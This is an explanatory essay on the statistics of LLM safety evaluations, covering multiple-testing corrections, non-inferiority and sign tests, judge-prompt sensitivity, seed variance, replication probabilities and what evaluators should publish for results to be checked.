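The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg can change which benchmark results are significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tests 36 correlations between benchmark scores. In one group of six, three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg and none under Holm. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compares corrections on data with planted effects. It includes the Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Benjamini–Hochberg detects more of the planted effects than Bonferroni, but many more of its findings are false. Holm gives almost the same results as Bonferroni.

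Corrections also make real differences harder to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample size by about 2.1. For 60 comparisons the factor would be about 2.2, which would raise Miller's 969 questions to roughly 2,160.

The right correction for multiple tests depends on what a significant result means. If it supports a claim that a model is better than the reference, Holm is a good choice. If it is a warning that a model is worse in some category, a strict correction will remove real warnings along with false ones, so Benjamini–Hochberg is more suitable, followed by a new test on fresh dialogues in the flagged categories. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends this kind of screening and confirmation for genetics and brain imaging.

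If a model must pass a non-inferiority test in all six categories, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. An unacceptable model falls short in at least one category, and it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test in that category. But a good model can often fail too. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it will pass all six only 26 percent of the time.

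Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), one result is significant if the correction covers only the main hypotheses, but not if it covers every comparison in the paper. The paper uses the narrower group and argues that replications and control checks shouldn't make the significance threshold stricter for the main claims. This is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the grouping had been fixed before the results were known. The paper does report the results under other groupings, so readers can see how much the choice affects them.

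### Small differences and rare disasters

A significant difference may be too small to matter. With 10,000 dialogues and a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of 0.02 points has a p-value of about 0.012, but no user would notice it. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports significant differences between the two languages for four models. It describes the results as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" because the differences were at most 4.8 points, within its margin of 10. That margin may be fine for matching the difficulty of puzzles, but it is as large as the gap between ChatGPT and Doubao in rates of unsafe health advice, which were 5 and 15 percent.

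Evaluators often report an effect size, the difference divided by the standard deviation, which is −0.07 for the first model in the non-inferiority example and −0.42 for the second. This makes results on different scales easier to compare, but it can mislead in safety work because a few terrible dialogues increase the standard deviation, which can make a fall in the mean look smaller. A difference in unsafe replies per 1,000 dialogues is easier to interpret. The number of users also matters, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is only 0.1 percentage points but means 1,000 more unsafe dialogues in every million.

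The mean can also stay within the margin while severe failures become common. Suppose a new model matches the old one on 95 percent of scenarios, but its score falls from 8 to 1 on the other 5 percent, which lowers its mean by 0.35 points. With a margin of 0.5, it would pass a paired non-inferiority test on 640 scenarios about 80 percent of the time. It would pass the sign test with the same margin even more easily, since 95 percent of the differences are zero. As the earlier example with two severe failures showed, neither a good mean nor a good majority limits how often the worst dialogues occur.

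Severe failures therefore need a separate limit. The 59 passes in 59 dialogues discussed earlier are enough to show a pass rate above 95 percent, but showing that severe failures occur in fewer than one in 1,000 dialogues requires 2,995 dialogues without one. Gong and colleagues classified none of the ten unsafe answers as a major risk, but a chatbot with no major failures in 20 answers could still have a true rate of major failures as high as 14 percent, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit.

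Two models with the same score can also fail on different questions. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the model it was compared with. In 128 of them, the two models did not get exactly the same questions right. If the same happened in a safety benchmark, a new model might pass questions on medication that the old one failed, and fail questions on self-harm that the old one passed, without any change in the score.

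### Intervals, probabilities and release rules

Many of these misreadings would be less likely if evaluators reported intervals instead of test results. Readers can mistake a p-value of 0.797 for evidence of equal safety, but they wouldn't make that mistake with an interval from −11 to 31 points. *Null regions* shows that an ordinary, non-inferiority or equivalence test is significant if the confidence interval lies entirely outside the values that the null hypothesis allows. Readers who have the interval can therefore apply their own margins.

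Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for small evaluations, partly because the same calculation gives the probability that one model is better than another. With their flat prior, which treats every unsafe rate as equally plausible before seeing the data, the probability that Doubao has a higher unsafe rate than ChatGPT is about 83 percent. That estimate is more useful than "no significant difference", but it leaves the ranking far from certain.

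The result depends on the prior, however. A flat prior implies an average unsafe rate of 50 percent before any data are collected, which is unrealistic for a modern chatbot. A more realistic prior could narrow the interval, but a company could use an optimistic prior to make its model look safer. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors to keep beliefs about a model's safety out of the results.

Supporters of tests can reply that a release decision needs a rule, because without one a company under pressure can point to the favourable end of any interval. This is a good argument for a rule, but the rule doesn't have to use a p-value. It could require the lower end of a 90 percent interval to be above −0.5, or require a probability of at least 95 percent that the true difference is above −0.5. With a standard noninformative prior, that probability is 97 percent for the first model in the non-inferiority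 example and 42 percent for the second, so both rules lead to the same decisions as the test.

A Bayesian rule can also account for the consequences of a wrong decision, for example by requiring more certainty for a chatbot that advises suicidal users than for one that recommends films. For failure rates, an exact test may be simpler. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) accepts a candidate procedure only if a binomial test shows that its loss rate is below 2.5 percent. Even with no losses, a single such test needs 119 independent cases.

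Any fixed threshold will treat some nearly identical results differently. An evaluator can soften this by postponing the decision on borderline results until there are more dialogues. But repeating the test at the same level gives a model that isn't safe enough another chance to pass. If a model falls short by exactly the margin, it has a 5 percent chance of passing with 50 dialogues. If the evaluator adds another 50 after a failure and tests all 100 at the same level, the chance of passing at some point rises to about 8 percent. The rule should state in advance how many extra dialogues are allowed, and use a stricter threshold at each stage to keep the overall chance at 5 percent.

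## Does a significant result show that an evaluation is reproducible?

Anyone who relies on a significant result will want to know whether it would come out the same again. The word "reproducible" covers at least three different things, and a small p-value contributes differently to each:

| Sense | What someone does again | What a small p-value contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Computational reproducibility | Runs the same code on the same stored outputs | Nothing |
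| Repeatability | Runs the same evaluation again | Some evidence that the score will stay on the same side of the reference |
| Replicability | Uses new dialogues, another judge or another team | Evidence about new dialogues of the same kind, but not about another judge |

A p-value can't be evidence of computational reproducibility because it is an output of the code. If a script reverses a rating scale by mistake, everyone who runs it will get the same wrong p-value.

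A small p-value is useful for judging repeatability because random variation in a model's replies adds to the spread of the scores, so a test with one run per dialogue allows for that variation. For replicability, the test allows for a new draw of dialogues from the same population, but only if the model, the simulated user and the judge stay the same.

### How often would an exact repeat be significant?

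In 1992 Steven Goodman calculated how often a repeat of a study would be significant, given the first study's p-value. Senn (2002), in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, accepts the calculation apart from slight numerical details. In the simplest version, the true difference equals the observed one and the repeat has the same size. The chance that the repeat has a p-value below 0.05 in the same direction is then

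Φ(z − 1.96)

where z is the first result in standard errors and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. A p-value of 0.05 means that z is 1.96, so the chance is Φ(0), or 50 percent. The first result was exactly on the threshold, and a repeat is as likely to fall short of it as to pass it.

| First p-value | True difference equals the observed one | True difference is uncertain | True difference is half the observed one |
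|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 percent | 50 percent | 16 percent |
| 0.01 | 73 percent | 67 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.001 | 91 percent | 83 percent | 38 percent |

The third column allows for error in the first estimate without assuming that the estimate is too high or too low. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) compares these two calculations and also finds that they agree at p = 0.05, but that allowing for the error lowers the chance at smaller p-values.

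These chances apply to reruns with new dialogues. Rerunning the same dialogues is an easier test, because the mix of scenarios can't change. If random variation in the replies makes up a quarter of the variance of the mean, the chance of a second significant result after a p-value of 0.01 is 89 percent with the same dialogues, compared with 73 percent with new ones. A second significant result with the same dialogues is therefore weaker evidence of replicability than one with new dialogues.

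Senn argues that the 50 percent chance is desirable. If a p-value of 0.05 almost guaranteed that a second study would produce one at least as small, researchers could count that study as evidence before running it. He adds that a long series of trials, half of them significant at the 5 percent level, would be convincing evidence of an effect.

A nonsignificant repeat does not by itself refute a significant first result. Suppose a first evaluation gives a z of 1.96 and a repeat of the same size gives 1.5, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.13. A difference this small could easily arise by chance, and pooling the two results gives a z of 2.45 and a p-value of 0.014, which is stronger evidence than the first evaluation gave alone.

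The meaning of such probabilities is still disputed. Mayo (2025), in *Modest replication probabilities of p-values–desirable, not regrettable*, sides with Senn and objects to explaining p-values through replication at all. A comment under the post puts the chance of a second significant result after a p-value of 0.05 at about 28 percent instead of 50. That figure matches a calculation in which the second result must be at least 2.77 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 and is stricter than Goodman's.

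### Why real repeats do worse

When the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology studies, only 35 of 97 results, or 36 percent, were significant again. *Adding variances of independent probability distributions to estimate probabilities of replication* (2024) gives the average original p-value as 0.028. For that p-value, Goodman's simplest formula gives a 59 percent chance that a repeat is significant. The observed 36 percent is clearly lower, although the comparison is rough because an average hides the range of p-values. The paper attributes the low rate to low power and calculates that an 80 percent chance of significance would have required three times the original number of observations.

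Low power and luck in the original results are both part of the explanation. If most new versions of a model are only slightly safer than the old one, a gap that just reaches significance will often combine a small true improvement with a lucky sample, and the luck doesn't carry over to the repeat. The last column of the table shows how much this matters when the true difference is half the observed one.

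*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that when a published finding is just significant, a repeat of the same size has about a 25 percent chance of being significant. The paper argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer significant results, can't explain the low rate at a given p-value, because it changes which p-values appear in print but not the true effects behind findings with the same p-value. This argument doesn't apply when researchers try several analyses and report the best one, since that changes what a given p-value means.

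A second team that repeats a language-model evaluation may also use an updated model, a different judge or a simulated user with different instructions, and the formula doesn't account for any of these changes.

### A biased judge can give the same wrong result every time

Suppose a model's true mean is 6.9, just below a pass mark of 7.0, but the judge rates every dialogue 0.4 points too high. The measured mean is then 7.3, and the SD is unchanged because the error is constant. With 100 dialogues and an SD of 0.8, t is 3.75 and the p-value is about 0.0003, so the model seems to be significantly above the pass mark even though its true mean is below it.

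New dialogues won't reveal the error if the same judge scores them. About 96 percent of repeats with 100 dialogues will again put the model significantly above the mark. Using 1,000 dialogues would only make the p-value smaller. A result can therefore be highly repeatable on new dialogues and still be wrong.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters. Six models replied once to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. Each prompt asked the judge either to check a reply claim by claim or to give one overall verdict, and either gave the judge the role of a safety expert or used neutral language. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout, so only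 the prompt changed.

The share of the same DeepSeek V3 replies that the judge classified as harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, depending on the judge's prompt. Changing only the prompt's wording, with the same structure and role, moved the share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

Changing the judge prompt could reverse the result of a significance test. Suppose a company had set a limit of 20 percent harmful replies. With about 400 replies, a rate of 13.3 percent would be significantly below the limit (p ≈ 0.001), while a rate of 37.5 percent would be significantly above it (p < 0.000000001). Each result would be statistically sound for its own judge prompt.

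The choice of requests gives DeepSeek V3's rate a standard error of about 2.2 points. The SD of its rate across the 12 judge prompts is 8.8 points, four times as large. A test on the labels from any one judge prompt accounts only for the variation from the choice of requests.

Two features of the study limit how far this applies to other benchmarks. Zhang has no human labels, so nobody can tell which prompt was closest to the truth. Copyright requests also account for much of the instability. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright requests were a quarter of the total, so they could move the overall rate by about 10 points. Judges may be steadier on questions about violence or self-harm, where the definition of harm is less disputed.

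### Do judge errors cancel when two models are compared?

A paired comparison subtracts one model's scores from the other's, which removes any constant bias. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, rely on this idea in SimpleAudit, their tool for comparing the safety of models without a labelled benchmark. They argue that taking differences between models reduces shared judge errors, but they don't measure by how much.

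Zhang's results show that the errors are not always shared. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate moved by 24.2 points across the judge prompts, but GPT-4.1's moved by only 2.1, so the gap between them ranged from 10.1 to 32.3 points. DeepSeek V3 had the higher rate with every prompt. For models with closer rates, the order depended on the prompt. One prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lower harmful rate than GLM-5 (5.8 against 7.9 percent), and another gave it a higher one (16.8 against 15.0 percent).

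Changing the judge model may add more variation. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts between three judge models. GLM-5 classified 14.2 percent of replies as harmful, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 7.9 percent as harmful. Zhang acknowledges that this difference can't be attributed to the judge model alone, because GLM-5 received only the wordings that had also made Claude strictest.

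In dialogue benchmarks, the simulated user, which Gautam and colleagues call the auditor, can matter even more than the judge. When they used a frontier model as auditor, it lowered all the safety-trained models' scores so much that the differences between them almost disappeared. Such an auditor is useful for finding weaknesses but poorly suited to ranking models, and a second team with a stronger auditor might well fail to replicate a real difference.

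### What reruns have found

Earlier research had found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken a model's safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how stable this finding is. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless instructions. They then gave each model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, another safety benchmark, and measured what share it fulfilled.

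When the same model was evaluated five times to measure repeatability, fine-tuned models generally varied more between runs than the original models did. In one run, a fine-tuned Llama model refused to insult Asian students and criticised the user for asking, and in another it wrote xenophobic abuse.

They also repeated the training five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of fulfilled requests was 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another. A test that treats the requests as independent gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the difference between those two models. Comparing the highest and lowest of five exaggerates the gap, but the p-value is still about 0.013 after a Bonferroni correction for the ten possible pairs. An evaluator who tested only one model from each of two training methods could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between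 the methods.

The broader finding was much more stable. Fine-tuning made the open models more harmful in every case, regardless of seed. GPT-4o-mini, however, became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested four models on 90 prompts at temperature zero, running each prompt first three times and then 100 times. With three runs, GPT-OSS-20B had a mean safety score of 0.989 and Gemma 3N E4B had 0.978. With 100 runs, GPT-OSS-20B had a failure rate of 7.8 percent and Gemma 3N E4B had 19.5 percent. The paper concludes that running each prompt only a few times hides real differences in reliability.

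Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A reply that neither clearly refuses nor gives harmful help gets half a point in the safety score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate. On the same scale as the three-run scores, the 100-run results are about 0.924 and 0.876. That is still a large drop, and the number of runs can't explain it, because more runs make an average more precise but don't systematically lower it. If replies to the same prompt are independent, the three-run scores are at least four standard errors above the 100-run results, so chance isn't a plausible explanation either. Something else probably differed between the two phases, such as the judging or the way the models were served.

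More runs do reduce the share of prompts with no observed failures. A prompt with a true failure rate of 2 percent has a 94 percent chance of showing no failures in three runs, but only a 13 percent chance in 100 runs. The paper reports this drop for every model, and it is a good reason to use many runs when looking for rare failures.

### Ten runs compared with themselves

Gautam and colleagues studied how many runs SimpleAudit needs. In this tool, an auditor talks with the tested model for several turns, and a judge rates the severity of any failure. The researchers ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times and measured how much the average of fewer runs typically differed from the ten-run average, on a scale from 0 to 100. For models with normal safety training, the difference fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. They concluded that ten runs are enough.

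The smaller sets of runs came from the same ten runs, however. An average of nine differs from the average of all ten only because one run is missing, and the gap is exactly

|missing run's score − ten-run average| / 9

The typical gap with nine runs must therefore be one ninth of the gap with one run, and 8.3 / 9 is 0.92. The reported fall would have occurred even if the scores had been random numbers. (This assumes that no run appears twice in a set. If runs could repeat, the gap would have fallen only to about 2.8 points.)

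We can still roughly estimate the real uncertainty from the data. If the scores are approximately normal, a typical gap of 8.3 points implies an SD of about 11 points between runs. The average of ten runs would then typically be about 2.8 points from its long-run value, which is three times the reported figure.

That estimate is for single scenarios, and averages over many scenarios vary less between runs. In a later test with 36 scenarios, two versions of the Borealis model had SDs of 4.4 and 5.0 points between runs, so their ten-run averages had standard errors of about 1.5 points. Ten runs may therefore be enough to detect the differences of 6 to 14 points that Gautam and colleagues found between larger models on those scenarios. A better check would be to compare the average of ten runs with the average of ten new ones.

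### A t-test across seeds or across dialogues?

Suppose a developer trains five models with the same method and different seeds, and they fulfil 73, 76, 78, 80 and 82 percent of 440 unsafe requests. The reference is an older method known to give 74 percent. A test across the requests gives a p-value of about 0.0001 for the last model, which is therefore significantly worse than the reference, and 0.63 for the first. Each test covers only one trained model, so its result provides little evidence about the method.

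A t-test on the five percentages is a test of the method. Their mean is 77.8 percent and their SD is 3.5 points, which gives t = 2.43 and p = 0.072. This test has only five observations, regardless of how many requests each model answered. It also treats the 440 requests as fixed. All five models answered the same requests, so if these are unusually hard, all five percentages rise together and the SD doesn't reflect it.

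To support a claim about new seeds and new dialogues, the evaluator has to include both sources of error. If S models each go through the same n dialogues, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²_seed / S + σ²_dialogue / n + σ²_rest / (S × n)

Here σ²_seed is the variance between the models' long-run averages, σ²_dialogue is the variance between dialogues, and σ²_rest covers everything specific to one model in one dialogue. A t-test across seeds leaves out σ²_dialogue, while a t-test across dialogues, after averaging over the models, leaves out σ²_seed. Mixed-effects models can estimate all three terms.

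A company releasing one trained model doesn't need to know how other seeds would have turned out. It should test that model across dialogues, averaging any reruns within each scenario. A researcher who claims that a training method is safer needs to test models trained with several seeds. Neither design shows whether the result would hold with a different judge. Estimating that variation requires several judges and a separate term in the formula.

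### Small shifts near the reference

An evaluator might hope that the sign test is less sensitive to the judge, because it ignores the size of each difference. This depends on how many scores are near the reference. Consider two sets of 20 dialogues with a reference of 7. In the first, 15 dialogues score 8.0 and five score 6.0. In the second, three score 9.5, twelve score 7.1 and five score 6.0. Then a new judge gives every dialogue 0.2 points less:

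| Data set | Judge | T-test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores near 7 | Original | t = 2.52, p = 0.021 | 15 above, 5 below, p = 0.041 |
| No scores near 7 | 0.2 points stricter | t = 1.51, p = 0.15 | 15 above, 5 below, p = 0.041 |
| Twelve scores just above 7 | Original | t = 0.75, p = 0.46 | 15 above, 5 below, p = 0.041 |
| Twelve scores just above 7 | 0.2 points stricter | t = −0.06, p = 0.95 | 3 above, 17 below, p = 0.003 |

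In the first data set, the sign test is steadier than the t-test because no dialogue's score crosses the reference. In the second, the scores of twelve dialogues cross it at once, and the sign test's result switches from significantly above the reference to significantly below it, while the t-test's result hardly changes.

An evaluator can check for this without a second judge by repeating the test with a plausible shift, such as 0.2 points, added to the scores and then subtracted from them. When ratings are whole numbers, a small shift in a judge's strictness has a similar effect if many dialogues are on the border between two ratings. If one of those ratings equals the reference, the number of ties can also change from one judge to another.

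### Choosing the test after seeing the scores

Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false-positive rate from 5 to about 8 percent if the scores are normal and the sample is large. The increase is modest because both tests use the same scores, so their statistics are correlated (at about 0.8). But the evaluator can also choose how to treat ties, which dialogues to exclude and what counts as a failure, and these choices can raise the rate further.

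In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the gap between Gemma's and GPT-OSS's failure rates depends heavily on the definition of failure. If only harmful replies count, Gemma fails 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS. If replies without a clear refusal count too, the ratio rises to 11.4. If incoherent replies also count, it drops to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produces many of them. The paper reports all three results side by side, so readers can see that Gemma fails more often under every definition and that only the size of the difference depends on the choice.

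Preregistration is the usual safeguard. Before collecting scores, the evaluator publishes or deposits a dated plan that fixes the claim, the reference, the test, the number of dialogues and the rules for ties and exclusions. An evaluator who departs from the plan should report both the planned and the revised analysis, as Vitali and Banaji did.

Gautam and colleagues use something similar called a claim contract. It fixes the scenarios, scoring rules, number of turns, sampling settings and number of reruns, and states which conclusions the results can and can't support. Changing any part creates a new instrument, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. This prevents many convenient changes, but a full preregistration would also specify the statistical test and its threshold.

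Preregistration is harder to enforce for language models than for clinical trials, because an evaluation may take only an afternoon. A team could run five evaluations in private, each with new dialogues, and register a plan only once it knows what to expect. If it instead reported the best of the five, the false-positive rate would be 23 percent. The plan should therefore disclose all earlier runs, and ideally an outside party should hold the final dialogues until the plan is fixed.

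A plan also doesn't correct a biased judge. If the judge prompt is too lenient, registering it in advance discloses the prompt but doesn't make it stricter. Zhang suggests that benchmarks could report the range of results over several judge prompts, though the study doesn't test whether this makes them more useful.

### What others need in order to check a result

A mean and a p-value are not enough for anyone to repeat the analysis, let alone the evaluation. A report that others can check should include the following:

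| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| The score of every dialogue in every run | Recalculate the test, try another one and count severe failures |
| The scenario, persona, template and language of each dialogue | Identify clusters and correct for them |
| The number of ties and the rule for handling them | Check whether the sign test depends on that rule |
| Every excluded dialogue, with the reason | See whether the exclusions could have changed the result |
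| Exact versions, settings and test dates for the model, judge and simulated user | Run the same evaluation again, or explain why they can't |
| All system prompts, judge prompts and scoring rules | Test whether another wording changes the conclusion |
| The dated plan, including the test, its direction and any margin | Separate planned analyses from later ones |
| The code and the stored replies | Reproduce the numbers and score the same replies with another judge |

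A result can depend on some of these details even when they seem minor. Zhang excluded 4.6 percent of the judge's outputs because the software couldn't read them. With some judge prompts, MiniMax M2's harmful rate was only 0.5 percent. If the judge's outputs for 4.6 percent of MiniMax M2's replies were missing and all of those replies were harmful, its true rate would be about 5 percent. That is unlikely, and Zhang found that other ways of handling the unreadable outputs led to the same main conclusions. But readers can assess the effect of the exclusions only because the paper reports them.

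*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* is a good example of how to report a judge model. It gives the exact version (gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18), the dates of use, the temperature, the full prompt and the rule for unreadable outputs, which none of the 72,620 judgments needed.

Stored replies are the hardest item to publish, because they may contain dangerous instructions or private conversations. An evaluator can publish the scores and cluster labels and give the replies only to approved reviewers. If nobody outside the team can see the replies, others can check the arithmetic but not whether the judge scored the replies correctly.
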